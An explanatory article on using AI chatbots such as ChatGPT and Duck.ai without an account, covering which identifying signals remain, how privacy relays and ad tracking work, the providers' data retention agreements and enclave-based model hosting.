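# Using AI chatbots without an account: logged-out access, privacy relays and what still identifies the user

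## What an account does, and what identifies a user without one

The AI model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on the servers of a company, the model provider, so every question a user types travels over the internet to that company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, required an account until 1 April 2024, when it began to let people chat without signing up, according to OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024). Logged-out access means using a chatbot at the provider's own site or app without an account. A privacy relay, run by another company, sends a user's prompt (the text the user submits) to a model provider under the relay's name and address instead of the user's. Duck.ai, run by the search company DuckDuckGo, is one example. Even without an account, both arrangements leave other traces that a company might use to recognise a user or even find the person.

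### One question, three routes

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord can evict her for calling the police about her partner. She is at home on her own laptop and could ask in three ways.

If she signs in to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives her question and the data her browser sends on any visit. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), that data includes her IP address, browser type and settings, operating system, time zone and the time of the request. OpenAI also estimates her location from the IP address. It already has the name, contact details and date of birth she gave when she registered, and a payment record if she pays for the service. The conversation stays in her account until she deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties (OpenAI, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*).

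If she logs out and asks again, OpenAI still receives the question, the IP address and the browser and device details, and lacks only the registration record. She can keep one conversation going at a time, and according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, she can reach it only during the current session in the same browser. That limit doesn't determine how long OpenAI keeps its own copy, and OpenAI's retention page gives no period for logged-out chats.

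On Duck.ai, her browser connects to DuckDuckGo instead, which receives her question, IP address, browser type and language. Under its *Privacy Policy*, DuckDuckGo uses the technical details briefly to deliver the page and screen out malicious bots, and does not save her IP address alongside her chats. According to *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, it removes her IP address and any other metadata containing personal information before sending the question to the provider of the model she picked, which may well be OpenAI. The provider still reads the same question, but the request appears to come from DuckDuckGo. Her internet service provider still sees her IP address, which DuckDuckGo concedes it cannot prevent, but cannot read the encrypted question.

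### What an account adds

An account is a lasting record that a provider keeps for one user, who creates it by registering and returns to it by logging in. It gives the provider an identifier for the user that stays the same across devices. ChatGPT users, for example, can forbid OpenAI to train its models on their conversations. This choice applies on every device if they are signed in, but only in the current browser if they are logged out, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. A logged-out user who clears the browser's data or switches to another device has to check the setting again, because OpenAI has no account in which to store it.

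An account keeps a user's saved chats together under one name, so a reviewer who looks into one worrying prompt may also be able to see chats from the months before it. The account also gives the provider a way to reach the user. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings as a possible measure, along with limiting or ending a person's access, and OpenAI describes these warnings as notices about activity associated with an account.

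A ChatGPT account generally does not require a phone number. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company requires a verified number when a developer creates a first API key (the password with which a developer's own software calls OpenAI's models), and may ask for one from users of Codex, its coding tool. Some users give a number at signup, since OpenAI's *Phone only signups* describes accounts created with a phone number and nothing else. Payment records also exist for users who pay. OpenAI's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists name, email address, payment information and transaction history as examples of what a subpoena for non-content data seeks.

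Finally, the provider can take an account away. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bind anyone who uses the service, so the tenant accepts them even when she is logged out, but many of their provisions concern the account. The holder must give accurate registration details, may not share the login, and is responsible for everything that happens under the account. OpenAI may suspend or delete the account for a breach, and the holder may appeal. If OpenAI begins a formal dispute, it first sends a notice to the email address on the account. A suspended subscriber loses saved work and a service she has paid for, while a logged-out visitor who loses access loses at most one conversation.

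An account still doesn't prove who the user is. The terms require accurate information, but anyone can open an email address under an invented name and register with it. A paid account is easier to link to its owner, because a card can usually be traced to a bank that knows the cardholder's identity.

### What remains when there is no account

An IP address is the number used to reach a device or a shared connection on the internet. Every website needs it to send back a response. Several people often share one address. For example, everyone on the tenant's home network, including her partner, may appear to OpenAI under the same one.

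A cookie is a small text file that a website stores on the user's device and reads back later. Some cookies are deleted when the session ends, and others last for years. OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists both kinds for chatgpt.com, including one named "oai-did" that lasts two years. If a long-lived cookie holds a value unique to one browser, the site can recognise that browser a month later without knowing who owns it. The site can no longer recognise the browser this way once the user deletes the cookie.

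A session identifier is a random value that links the requests of one visit and is lost when the visit ends or the user clears the browser data. Chatbots need something like it to keep a conversation in order, and it can also serve as a limited substitute for an account. OpenAI recommends that developers who build products on its models attach a safety identifier to each request, an opaque code that lets OpenAI tell end users apart without learning their names. For users who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a session identifier instead.

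A browser fingerprint is a set of browser and device properties that together may single out one browser. Screen size, language, time zone and operating system are each common to millions of people, but the combination may not be. The tenant has no file to delete, because these are properties of her machine and browser, and her browser discloses many of them when it loads a page. The details that OpenAI collects from every visitor could be combined into a fingerprint, whether or not anyone does so.

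A privacy relay hides the user's IP address from the model provider. It also keeps the provider's cookies out of her browser, which connects only to the relay. But the relay cannot hide what she writes. If her prompt includes her name, her street and her landlord's name, the model provider receives all three, with or without a relay.

### Linking, tracing and the anonymity set

These signals can be used to link requests or to trace them, and much confusion about "anonymous" chatbots comes from treating the two as the same. Linking means establishing that two requests came from the same user, whether or not anyone knows the user's name. Tracing means establishing which named person sent a request. A two-year cookie can link a user's requests without revealing who the user is. A single prompt signed with a full name may help a great deal in tracing its author, even if there is no other request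 to link it to. An account under an invented name links everything its holder does but doesn't, on its own, show who the holder is.

The last case is pseudonymous use. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) describes a pseudonym as a name that someone assumes in one context to avoid revealing the identities attached to their other names. Artificial labels count too, so a cookie value can be a pseudonym that the user never chose and may not know about. The paper adds that pseudonymity is stronger when the user attaches less personal data to the pseudonym and uses it less often and in fewer places. By that measure, a logged-out user who keeps the same cookie for a year of conversations is pseudonymous to the provider, but closer to an account holder than she probably realizes.

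Anonymous use requires more. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines a person as anonymous when an observer cannot sufficiently identify that person within a set of people, called the anonymity set. For a chatbot, the anonymity set is everyone who could have sent a given request, and its size depends on the observer. While the tenant's question passes through Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo can see her IP address, so for DuckDuckGo the set is roughly her household. The model provider has only the text and DuckDuckGo's address, so for the provider the set starts out as everyone who uses Duck.ai.

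Cooper and colleagues describe an older example of the same design. A person making an internet phone call can ask a trusted intermediary to withhold the caller's verified identity. The recipient sees a call from "Anonymous", who could be any of that intermediary's customers. They note that the recipient may still get personal data from other parts of the message.

Linking messages weakens anonymity because it shrinks the anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent them. Pfitzmann and Hansen treat two messages as unlinkable when an observer's estimate of the chance that one person sent both is close to 1/n, where n is the number of possible senders. As an invented example, 10,000 people use a relay on a given day. One prompt mentions a town where 200 of them live, and another mentions night shifts on a hospital ward, which fits 50 of them. If nothing links the prompts, the chance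 that one person wrote both is about 1 in 10,000, and each prompt keeps its own anonymity set of 200 or 50 people. If a session identifier links them, the author must live in the town and also work those shifts. Assuming the two facts are independent, the expected number of such people is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.005, or one, so the anonymity set almost disappears without anyone looking up a name.

An anonymity set of thousands also protects poorly when one member is far more likely than the rest to be the sender. And most of Pfitzmann and Hansen's definitions assume that the observer learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. That assumption is reasonable for a sealed letter, but it mostly fails for chatbots because the model provider usually has to read the prompt to answer it.

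### What someone can do with the signals

A provider, relay or public authority can take six actions to enforce a rule against a user. They are listed here by how much knowledge of the user they require, from least to most.

1. Refuse one request. The text of the prompt is enough. When it opened ChatGPT to people without accounts, OpenAI blocked prompts and answers in a wider range of categories for them.
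2. End a session. The company has to know which requests belong to the present visit, and a session identifier tells it. The user can start another visit at once.
3. Limit the rate of use. Counting a user's requests over a day takes a signal that outlives the session, such as an IP address or a lasting cookie. Errors are fairly cheap, because a person wrongly counted as a heavy user can wait.
4. Block a returning user. This means recognising someone who now has a motive to look like somebody else. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a ban may extend to the same user's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones. Phone numbers help: under OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, the company frees the number of a deleted consumer account after 30 days, but not if it had disabled the account for a violation.
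5. Report a person to the authorities. The report is of most use if it contains something that leads to a person. It can go out without that. DuckDuckGo has a contractor check uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, without passing on the user's IP address, and flagged images go to the authorities.
6. Answer a court order. The company must find the records that the order describes, and it can hand over only what it holds. OpenAI (2025) requires police requests to identify the account unambiguously, and according to OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* a name, an IP address, a street address or a phone number alone may not be enough to find one. Whether a warrant could instead quote a prompt and ask who wrote it is a question that Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre at Stanford University, put in response to one of the first known warrants for ChatGPT data.

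Ending a session, limiting use and blocking a returning user all depend on linking. Reports and court orders are used to try to trace a user, usually starting from whatever links a company has kept.

Providers' rules tend to assume that users can be identified. OpenAI advises developers that their users should generally register and log in, and that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces risk further, but it offers ChatGPT to logged-out visitors. DuckDuckGo forbids a long list of harmful uses and reserves the right to suspend offenders. However, according to its *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, nobody can tell whether a given person submitted a given prompt. Because the company cannot tie a ban to a person, a ban does little to stop a determined user.

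But most people who would rather not give a name want to ask about a symptom, a debt, an immigration problem or a violent partner, not evade a ban. Cooper and colleagues note that people hold back from some activities because they fear for their reputation or do not want to be observed. For the tenant, the danger may come from her partner rather than a company or court. If he knows her password, he can read her questions in the saved history.

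## Using a chatbot at the provider's own site without an account

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts on 1 April 2024, when more than 100 million people were already using it each week. OpenAI said it wanted to reach anyone who was curious about AI but did not want to set up an account. It has since added web search to logged-out access, extended that access across Europe, and begun showing advertisements to logged-out users.

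### The launch and its safeguards

The change reached users gradually, and at first only in some countries. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) identified the model as GPT-3.5 in *OpenAI*, a blog note from that day. GPT-3.5 was weaker than GPT-4, which subscribers paid for. OpenAI could train its models on logged-out chats unless the visitor turned this off. Visitors needed an account to save and share chats, talk to ChatGPT by voice or give it standing instructions.

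OpenAI explained why it blocks a wider range of prompts and answers for signed-out users in a statement to TechCrunch, quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT extra free but with one big catch*. The model already refused to generate harmful content for all users, and the additional safeguards covered other content that OpenAI considered inappropriate for signed-out use. The company said it had considered how people might misuse a logged-out service, given GPT-3.5's capabilities and the risk assessments OpenAI had completed.

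Willison and The Verge both pointed out that OpenAI didn't name the extra categories. A logged-out user who got a refusal therefore had to sign in and ask again to find out whether the question was blocked for everyone or only for people without an account. Age is one likely reason for the stricter rules, since OpenAI has dates of birth only for account holders. OpenAI's current help page on logged-out use doesn't mention the wider blocking, so it is unclear whether the same rules apply to the much stronger models of 2026.

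### ChatGPT's logged-out tier in late 2026

Logged-out users gained features one at a time. In February 2025 Emma Roth of The Verge reported that they could use ChatGPT's search engine, which OpenAI had launched for paying subscribers four months earlier. Around the same time the iPhone app began to work without a login, according to TestingCatalog's *Improved ChatGPT memory feature reaches more users on mobile and desktop*. The app showed buttons for voice conversations and "Thinking", which gives the model more time to reason, but users had to log in to use either.

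In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Fast answers, quick replies to common factual questions, for both logged-in and logged-out users. According to Devicebase's *Fast answers in ChatGPT* (2026), these replies don't use a person's past chats, so they are no worse without an account.

An earlier version of OpenAI's help page excluded European users outside the UK from logged-out access. The current version includes them, but OpenAI warns that some people may still have to log in before sending a message, depending on their location or network.

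The table compares logged-out access with a free account and a paid Plus subscription in late 2026. Its sources are the help page for logged-out users, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| | Logged out | Free account | Plus subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the GPT-5.6 Sol model | No | No | Yes |
| Conversations | One at a time | Many; text chats unlimited unless OpenAI suspects abuse | Many; limits vary by model |
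| Chat history | Lost when the session ends or a new chat starts | Saved | Saved |
| Where the training opt-out is stored | In the browser | In the account | In the account |
| Advertisements | Possible | Possible, with an ad-free option that has lower limits | None |

In July 2026, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that neither free nor logged-out users could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. Subscribers have since received GPT-6. OpenAI does not name the model that answers logged-out users. For free accounts, it names a smaller model, Luna, but its pages differ on the version. The page on models lists GPT-5.6 Luna, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced GPT-6 Luna for free users in October.

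A logged-out user also cannot generate images, upload files or use the advanced voice mode, according to Zenken's *ChatGPT Without Logging In*. This company blog post is a weaker source than OpenAI's own pages, but it is consistent with the login prompts TestingCatalog saw in the app.

Logged-out use is limited to one conversation, so a user who starts a new chat can no longer reach the old one. She can keep her latest conversation by logging in or creating an account, and it then appears in the account's sidebar. Suppose the tenant who asked whether her landlord can evict her did so logged out so that her partner wouldn't find the question. If she then registers to upload her lease, the conversation she meant to keep separate will be in her saved history.

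Whether OpenAI trains on logged-out chats by default now depends on the user's location and settings. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, which listed no exceptions, it did train on them by default. A user who clears her cookies for privacy may also lose her opt-out from training.

People with an account can also leave less data behind by using ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which does not use or update the memory ChatGPT keeps about them and shows no advertisements. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI deletes these chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for safety or legal reasons. The tenant therefore has to choose between a chat that OpenAI can connect to her account but promises to delete, and a logged-out chat without her name for which OpenAI has set no deletion date.

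### What OpenAI collects from every visitor

OpenAI's US privacy policy of September 2026 has no separate section for logged-out use. Apart from the registration details, most of what it lists can come from anyone who visits. Besides the prompts, IP address, browser details, request times and estimated location, the list covers:

- **Uploads:** any files, images or audio that the person provides.
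- **Usage data:** the features a person uses, the content she views, her feedback on answers, her country and the type of connection.
- **Device information:** the device's name and identifiers, depending on the device and its settings.
- **Precise location:** only if the person chooses to share it.
- **Cookies:** used, among other things, to remember the preferences of people who are not logged in.

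OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) repeats this list and gives more detail on how the company uses the data. For example, OpenAI uses IP addresses and device identifiers to detect abuse, and analyses log data to find fraud. It also receives information from security partners and advertisers.

Not having an account can make it harder to exercise legal rights over this data. Depending on where they live, people can ask OpenAI to give them a copy of their data or to delete it. Under the US policy, OpenAI may ask people without an account for additional personal data to verify their identity, and it refuses requests from anyone it cannot verify. To have a logged-out chat deleted, the tenant might have to tell OpenAI more about herself than she did when she used the service. Even then, her name alone would not show that the chat was hers, because she never attached it to the chat.

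### Advertisements for logged-out users

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. The test covered only logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that OpenAI's help page at the time listed logged-out use among the cases where ads would not appear.

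That changed within about two months. In April AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* described a woman who asked ChatGPT how to structure her résumé while logged out. In 10 to 15 minutes she saw two ads, for the design service Canva and the job-search tool JobCopilot. A prompt to log in or sign up partly covered one of them. An OpenAI spokesperson had said in February that the next round of testing would include logged-out users, but the company made no announcement when that round began and declined to comment to AdExchanger. OpenAI still stated on its website that logged-out users would see no ads in the first phase.

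OpenAI now acknowledges these ads on its help page and says that ads in logged-out use are "appropriate for all audiences". Only eligible logged-in users can see ads for mature content. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18, based on the stated age, how long the account has existed and how the person uses it. Without an account, it has much less information for judging age, so it restricts the content of the ads instead.

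#### How the current conversation selects an ad

OpenAI does not say how it chooses ads for logged-out users. For all users, it considers the current chat and basic context such as general location and language. If a user has personalised ads switched on, OpenAI may also use past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads. Logged-out users have no saved chats or memory, so OpenAI has mainly the current chat to go on. The résumé ads fit this explanation, as does the method in OpenAI's European policy for non-personalised ads, which uses the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, found much the same arrangement for free accounts before personalisation begins.

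Advertisers compete for the space in an auction, which OpenAI describes to them in *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. Each advertiser sets a maximum bid and can supply "context hints" that describe conversations where its product may be relevant. A removal company, for instance, might describe conversations about moving house. OpenAI then weighs the bids by relevance and holds a second-price auction, in which the runner-up's bid generally determines what the winner pays. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click.

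OpenAI says it never gives advertisers a user's chats, name or IP address, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. It also keeps ads away from sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics. It is less clear whether a tenant's question about eviction and the police would count as sensitive.

Clicking an ad reveals more to the advertiser, whose site receives the visitor's IP address, as any website does. Advertisers can also add tracking labels to the ad's link to tell that a visitor came from ChatGPT. A firm that runs separate ads for separate subjects could infer roughly what the conversation was about without OpenAI sharing any of it.

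Logged-out users also have fewer ways to avoid ads. OpenAI offers its ad controls to users on the Free and Go plans. Account holders can also remove ads altogether by paying for Plus or by choosing the ad-free version of the Free plan, which allows fewer messages and lacks tools such as image generation.

#### Cookies beyond the chat

OpenAI's advertising system may also be able to link a logged-out chat to the person's browsing on other sites. The security researcher Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced how the system identifies a browser. While ChatGPT is open, the page generates a random identifier, and an OpenAI server signs a token valid for 60 seconds. OpenAI's advertising server then stores the identifier in the browser as a cookie. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT put OpenAI's code on their own websites. When the same browser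 loads one of those sites, it sends the cookie back to OpenAI with data about the page.

Over several months, Buchodi observed this code from 936 advertisers on 1,029 website addresses. The token Buchodi published came from a signed-in user and tied the identifier to that user's account, but ChatGPT has a separate route for requesting a token when the user is signed out. This suggests that logged-out browsers can also receive an identifier, which would let OpenAI link a chat to visits to advertisers' websites without learning the person's name. The published token also recorded that the user had allowed analytics, so refusing optional cookies may prevent the link.

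It is less clear what OpenAI does with such links. Its help page says it chooses ads using information that stays within ChatGPT. Its US policy says it uses information from advertisers, such as purchases, to measure how well ads work. Its European policy goes further and says advertisers' information can also help select personalised ads, if the user consents.

OpenAI also uses cookies to advertise its own products on other companies' platforms. In spring 2026 it told free users that it was sharing limited data, such as cookie identifiers and email addresses, with advertising partners, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. The shared data did not include chats. WIRED found the sharing setting already on in two free accounts but not for paying users. A logged-out visitor has given no email address, but her browser may still hold a cookie. OpenAI's US policy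 lets her opt out in ChatGPT's settings, through a link on its website, or with Global Privacy Control, a signal that some browsers send to every site to refuse such sharing.

### Other assistants

Other companies besides OpenAI also dropped the account requirement. Roth noted that Perplexity, a search service that answers questions with AI, let people search without an account by February 2025. By 2025, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had also begun to answer visitors who were not signed in. Anthropic required an account for its assistant Claude and has since asked some users to verify their identity.

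Anthropic also differs on advertising. Days before OpenAI began testing ads, Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free and mocked OpenAI's plans in a Super Bowl commercial, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026). A company that sells no ads earns nothing directly from anonymous visitors and can only hope that some will later subscribe.

### Why companies offer logged-out access, and why they limit it

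OpenAI said it wanted to reach people who would not bother to register, which is plausible. Willison agreed that the effort of creating an account had kept a huge number of people from trying a chatbot. But the company also had commercial reasons. The Verge reported that when OpenAI dropped the account requirement, visits to ChatGPT had slipped from their May 2023 peak of more than an estimated 1.8 billion.

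Competition with search engines also put pressure on chatbot providers to drop the login requirement. People are used to searching Google or Bing without logging in, so a rival that requires an account is at a disadvantage. Roth observed that ChatGPT would compete directly with both once its search no longer required a login.

Advertising later gave OpenAI a way to earn money from logged-out visitors. More than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users do not pay, according to The Decoder, and every answer costs the company money. Some early advertisers could not spend their full budgets because ChatGPT showed too few ads, an advertising executive told AdExchanger, and OpenAI had cut the minimum spend from $200,000 to $50,000. Showing ads to logged-out users let these advertisers reach more people.

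It is not known how many people use ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) put the total number of users at 1 billion a week in August 2026, but did not separate those with accounts from those without. Logged-out users would be hard even for OpenAI to count, because one person who clears her cookies or changes devices can look like several visitors. Research that samples account holders misses logged-out users entirely, so it may undercount the questions that people prefer to ask without their name attached. OpenAI does track outages of the logged-out service separately. Its *Issues accessing ChatGPT for logged-out users* (2026) records a full outage on 13 May that lasted about 25 minutes.

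OpenAI appears to withhold features from logged-out users for several reasons. It also withholds GPT-5.6 Sol from free account holders, so the barrier to using that model is payment rather than anonymity. Saved history and standing instructions must be stored between visits, and an account is the obvious place to store them.

Image generation is a more useful example, because free users do get it once they log in, up to three images a day according to Zenken. OpenAI still limits images, among other tools, on its free plan, while text chats there are unlimited, which suggests that images cost it more. A daily limit is also easier to enforce on an account than on a visitor who can clear her cookies and start again. Each button that leads to a login page also gives people a reason to register, and OpenAI then has their email address, their stated age and, if they allow it, a chat history it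 can use to choose their ads.

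## How a privacy relay passes a prompt to the model provider

When the tenant asks her question through Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo receives the technical details that OpenAI would otherwise receive. Her privacy therefore depends on how DuckDuckGo handles those details and on what the model provider has agreed to do with her question.

### From the browser to the model and back

The tenant's browser encrypts her question and sends it to DuckDuckGo, whose servers decrypt it and briefly hold both the text and her IP address. In a June 2026 podcast, a DuckDuckGo engineer said that a tool on the company's servers checks every incoming prompt to see whether the user wants an image. If she does, the tool calls OpenAI's GPT Image 2, regardless of which model she has been chatting with. Someone who chose Anthropic's Claude to avoid OpenAI may therefore still send her image requests to an OpenAI model.

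DuckDuckGo then removes the IP address and other identifying metadata, and adds a few details that help the model answer. DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?* lists these as the date, the user's time zone and the units of measurement common in her region. DuckDuckGo estimates the region by looking up the IP address in a database that matches addresses to places. Its list of shared details doesn't include a safety identifier, the code that would let OpenAI tell one Duck.ai user from another.

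A user can also let DuckDuckGo pass on her approximate city, though this setting is off by default. If she turns it on, DuckDuckGo guesses the nearest city from her IP address, includes it in the instructions to the model, and then discards both the guess and the address. The tenant might want this when she asks which local court handles evictions. But the provider can then learn her town even when her prompt doesn't mention it, which shrinks her anonymity set. Millions of people share a time zone, while a small town may have only a handful of Duck.ai users at a given hour.

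The model provider receives the question, these added details and DuckDuckGo's address. The company that receives the question is not always the one that made the model. DuckDuckGo uses Microsoft's cloud, Azure, as a backup for both OpenAI and Anthropic models, so a question for Claude may go to Microsoft instead of Anthropic. One DuckDuckGo page lists Mistral as the company that runs the Mistral models, while another lists the hosting company together.ai.

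The answer returns to the tenant's browser through DuckDuckGo. If she asks a follow-up question, the model needs the earlier exchange to understand it. By default neither DuckDuckGo nor the provider keeps a lasting copy, so the earlier messages presumably have to be sent again with the new one. The provider would then be able to tell that the messages belong to one conversation, even without a session identifier. It would have more difficulty linking that conversation to one she starts the next day, unless she repeats personal details or her writing style is recognizable.

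### Where the chats are stored

Duck.ai saves conversations on the user's own device by default. According to DuckDuckGo's *Is my Duck.ai chat history private?*, neither DuckDuckGo nor the model providers can open this history. Safari deletes the history after seven days without a visit to Duck.ai, while some other browsers keep it until the user clears it.

This protects the tenant from a data breach at DuckDuckGo, but not from her partner if he uses the same laptop. She can turn off chat history in Duck.ai's settings. The Fire Button in DuckDuckGo's browser clears browsing data, but by default it leaves Duck.ai chats in place. Duck.ai has its own Fire Button for chats, but it doesn't delete pinned ones.

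An optional feature called Sync & Backup stores chats on DuckDuckGo's servers. The user's device encrypts the chats before uploading them. The key stays on the user's devices and in a recovery code, and DuckDuckGo has no copy of it. DuckDuckGo deletes the backup if nobody opens it for 18 months. Connecting a second device merges the chat histories on both, so if the tenant connected a shared family computer, her questions would be copied onto it.

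Since October 2026, users have also been able to share a chat through a link. Kaiser (2026), in *Duck.ai now lets you share chats, privately and on your terms*, explains that the browser encrypts the chat before uploading it and puts the key in the link itself, after the "#" sign. Browsers normally don't send that part of a link to the server, so DuckDuckGo cannot read the chat it stores. It deletes the chat after 48 hours unless the user picks another period. Anyone who has the link can read the chat and save a copy.

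### How DuckDuckGo studies what people ask

DuckDuckGo wants to know what people use Duck.ai for, and it has two ways of finding out without storing their prompts.

In the first, DuckDuckGo's servers turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the servers can find the closest match in a public collection of chatbot conversations. DuckDuckGo stores the matching public prompt and discards the embedding without writing it to disk. If the tenant asks whether her landlord can evict her for calling the police about her partner, DuckDuckGo might store a stranger's question about eviction notices, without her wording or any names she mentioned.

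The second method uses a random sample of messages. The model provider already handling the chat assigns each sampled message to one of about 40 broad topics, such as coding help, health questions or shopping. DuckDuckGo then discards the message and stores the topic with the hour, the model, the type of subscription, the platform, and the approximate country and language. It samples messages individually, so picking one doesn't make the user's other messages more likely to be picked.

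DuckDuckGo says nobody can connect these records to a user. That is probably true for an English-language question from the United States. But a record might describe only one person if it shows a health question sent at 3 a.m. from a very small country, in an unusual language, by a top-tier subscriber. Someone would still need another source to identify that person, and would learn only the topic of the question.

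DuckDuckGo also collects aggregate data, such as the number of messages in a session and the features people use. Users have to take the company's word that it discards the embeddings and the sampled messages.

### Voice chat and dictation

DuckDuckGo added voice chat in February 2026, with OpenAI as the provider, according to MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo Adds AI Voice Chat to Duck.ai With Privacy Protections*. Voice chat divides information between the two companies differently from text chat. The user's browser opens an encrypted audio connection to OpenAI through a DuckDuckGo relay, and DuckDuckGo's *Is Duck.ai voice chat and dictation private?* states that DuckDuckGo cannot decrypt the audio. OpenAI receives the audio but doesn't learn the caller's IP address, which DuckDuckGo can see.

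The drawback is that OpenAI receives the user's actual voice. DuckDuckGo warns that a voice can be a biometric identifier, a physical trait that could identify someone. If OpenAI also had recordings of the user from a signed-in account, it could in principle compare the voices and link the two. DuckDuckGo says that neither company keeps audio after the session ends, and that its contract lets OpenAI use the audio only to provide the service.

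The DuckDuckGo engineer who worked on voice chat said on the podcast that the company could have turned speech into text first, but that this can lose nuances in how a person speaks. Users who don't need those nuances reveal less by typing.

Dictation works more like text chat. The device records up to five minutes of speech and sends the file to OpenAI through DuckDuckGo's server. OpenAI returns a transcript, which the user can edit before sending it to any model. OpenAI therefore receives the recording even when the user sends the text to another company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude.

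### What the model providers have agreed to delete

Once the text reaches the model provider, in most cases only an agreement limits what the provider does with it. The strictest agreements require zero data retention, which means the provider deletes prompts and responses as soon as it has answered. DuckDuckGo said on its help page in late 2026 that all of Duck.ai's providers had agreed to this. It said they had also agreed not to train models on the chats or give them to third parties for those parties' own commercial use.

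The help page lists some exceptions. One is prompt caching, in which OpenAI and Anthropic may keep a chat in short-term memory for up to an hour without writing it to disk. Each follow-up message includes the earlier conversation, so the provider saves time and money by reusing the work it has already done on that part.

Anthropic may also keep chats when the law requires it or when it needs them to combat malicious use, and DuckDuckGo gives no time limit for this. DuckDuckGo lists neither exception for Azure. A question to the same Claude model may therefore fall under different retention rules depending on whether Anthropic or Microsoft processes it.

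DuckDuckGo's terms, last updated on 16 November 2026, are looser. They require providers to delete what they receive once they no longer need it to produce an answer, and "at most within 30 days", with limited exceptions for safety and legal compliance.

Suppose the tenant asks her question on 1 December, and ten days later a hacker breaks into the provider's systems or a court orders the provider to hand over chats. According to the help page, the provider would no longer have her chat unless an exception applied, but under the terms it could still have the full text, including any names she typed.

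The 30-day wording is probably left over from an earlier arrangement. A participant in the forum thread *Thoughts on DuckDuckGo AI Chat?* quoted the same sentence in March 2025, and the terms still name together.ai, which is missing from the help page's table of providers. The terms also state that some models have zero data retention, and they refer users to a privacy notice within each chat. Thirty days may therefore be a maximum, with every current provider keeping prompts for less time. But the terms are what users accept, and DuckDuckGo kept the sentence when it revised them in November, so a cautious user would assume that a provider might keep her prompt for a month.

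Under either version, she is relying on contracts between other companies. She can't tell from the answer she gets whether the provider deleted her question or secretly kept it.

### Models that run inside protected hardware

Two of Duck.ai's free models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, don't depend on a promise of deletion in the same way. Anyone can download and run both, and a company called Tinfoil runs them for Duck.ai in a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an enclave as an isolated area of a computer that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

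The aim is to let the model read the text while hiding it from the people who run the server. Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) that other ways to keep prompts private either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower.

#### How a user's software can check the server

Encrypted memory alone would not be enough, because Tinfoil could load a program that copied every prompt. The user's software therefore needs proof of which program is running, called attestation. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes how this works:

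1. Tinfoil publishes the security-critical code. An automated build computes hashes of it, short values that change if anything in the code changes, and records the expected values in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
2. When the server starts, its processor computes hashes of the software it loads and signs them with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. It also checks that the graphics chips are in their protected mode, and stops if they are not.
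3. The enclave checks the model's files against a published value, so Tinfoil cannot quietly substitute another model.
4. The user's software compares the signed report with the public log. It also checks that the encryption key it is about to use belongs to that enclave. Only then does it send the prompt.

An ordinary provider can read prompts and promises to delete them, but Tinfoil's staff cannot read them at all. If Tinfoil changed the program to copy prompts, the hashes would also change, and this would be visible in the public log.

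Tinfoil still learns some details of each request because its enclave sends out billing records. These include the time, the model, the customer's key and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For Duck.ai, the customer is presumably DuckDuckGo, not the individual user.

#### What the hardware leaves open

It is unclear whether the user's browser or DuckDuckGo's servers carry out these checks. Tinfoil's *Proxy encrypted requests through your backend* explains how a relay can forward prompts that it cannot read. The user's device checks the enclave and encrypts the prompt for it, so the relay can read only the labels needed for delivery. DuckDuckGo doesn't say whether Duck.ai works this way. It promises that Tinfoil cannot see prompts, but doesn't promise the same about itself. It also describes computing an embedding of each message without exempting these two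 models, which suggests that its servers can read prompts sent to them too.

Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the building where the server stands. An engineer at Ritual, a company that uses the same kind of hardware, argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that attestation has a structural gap. The signed report shows what software is running, but it doesn't by itself show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or in a laboratory where someone is trying to extract its secrets.

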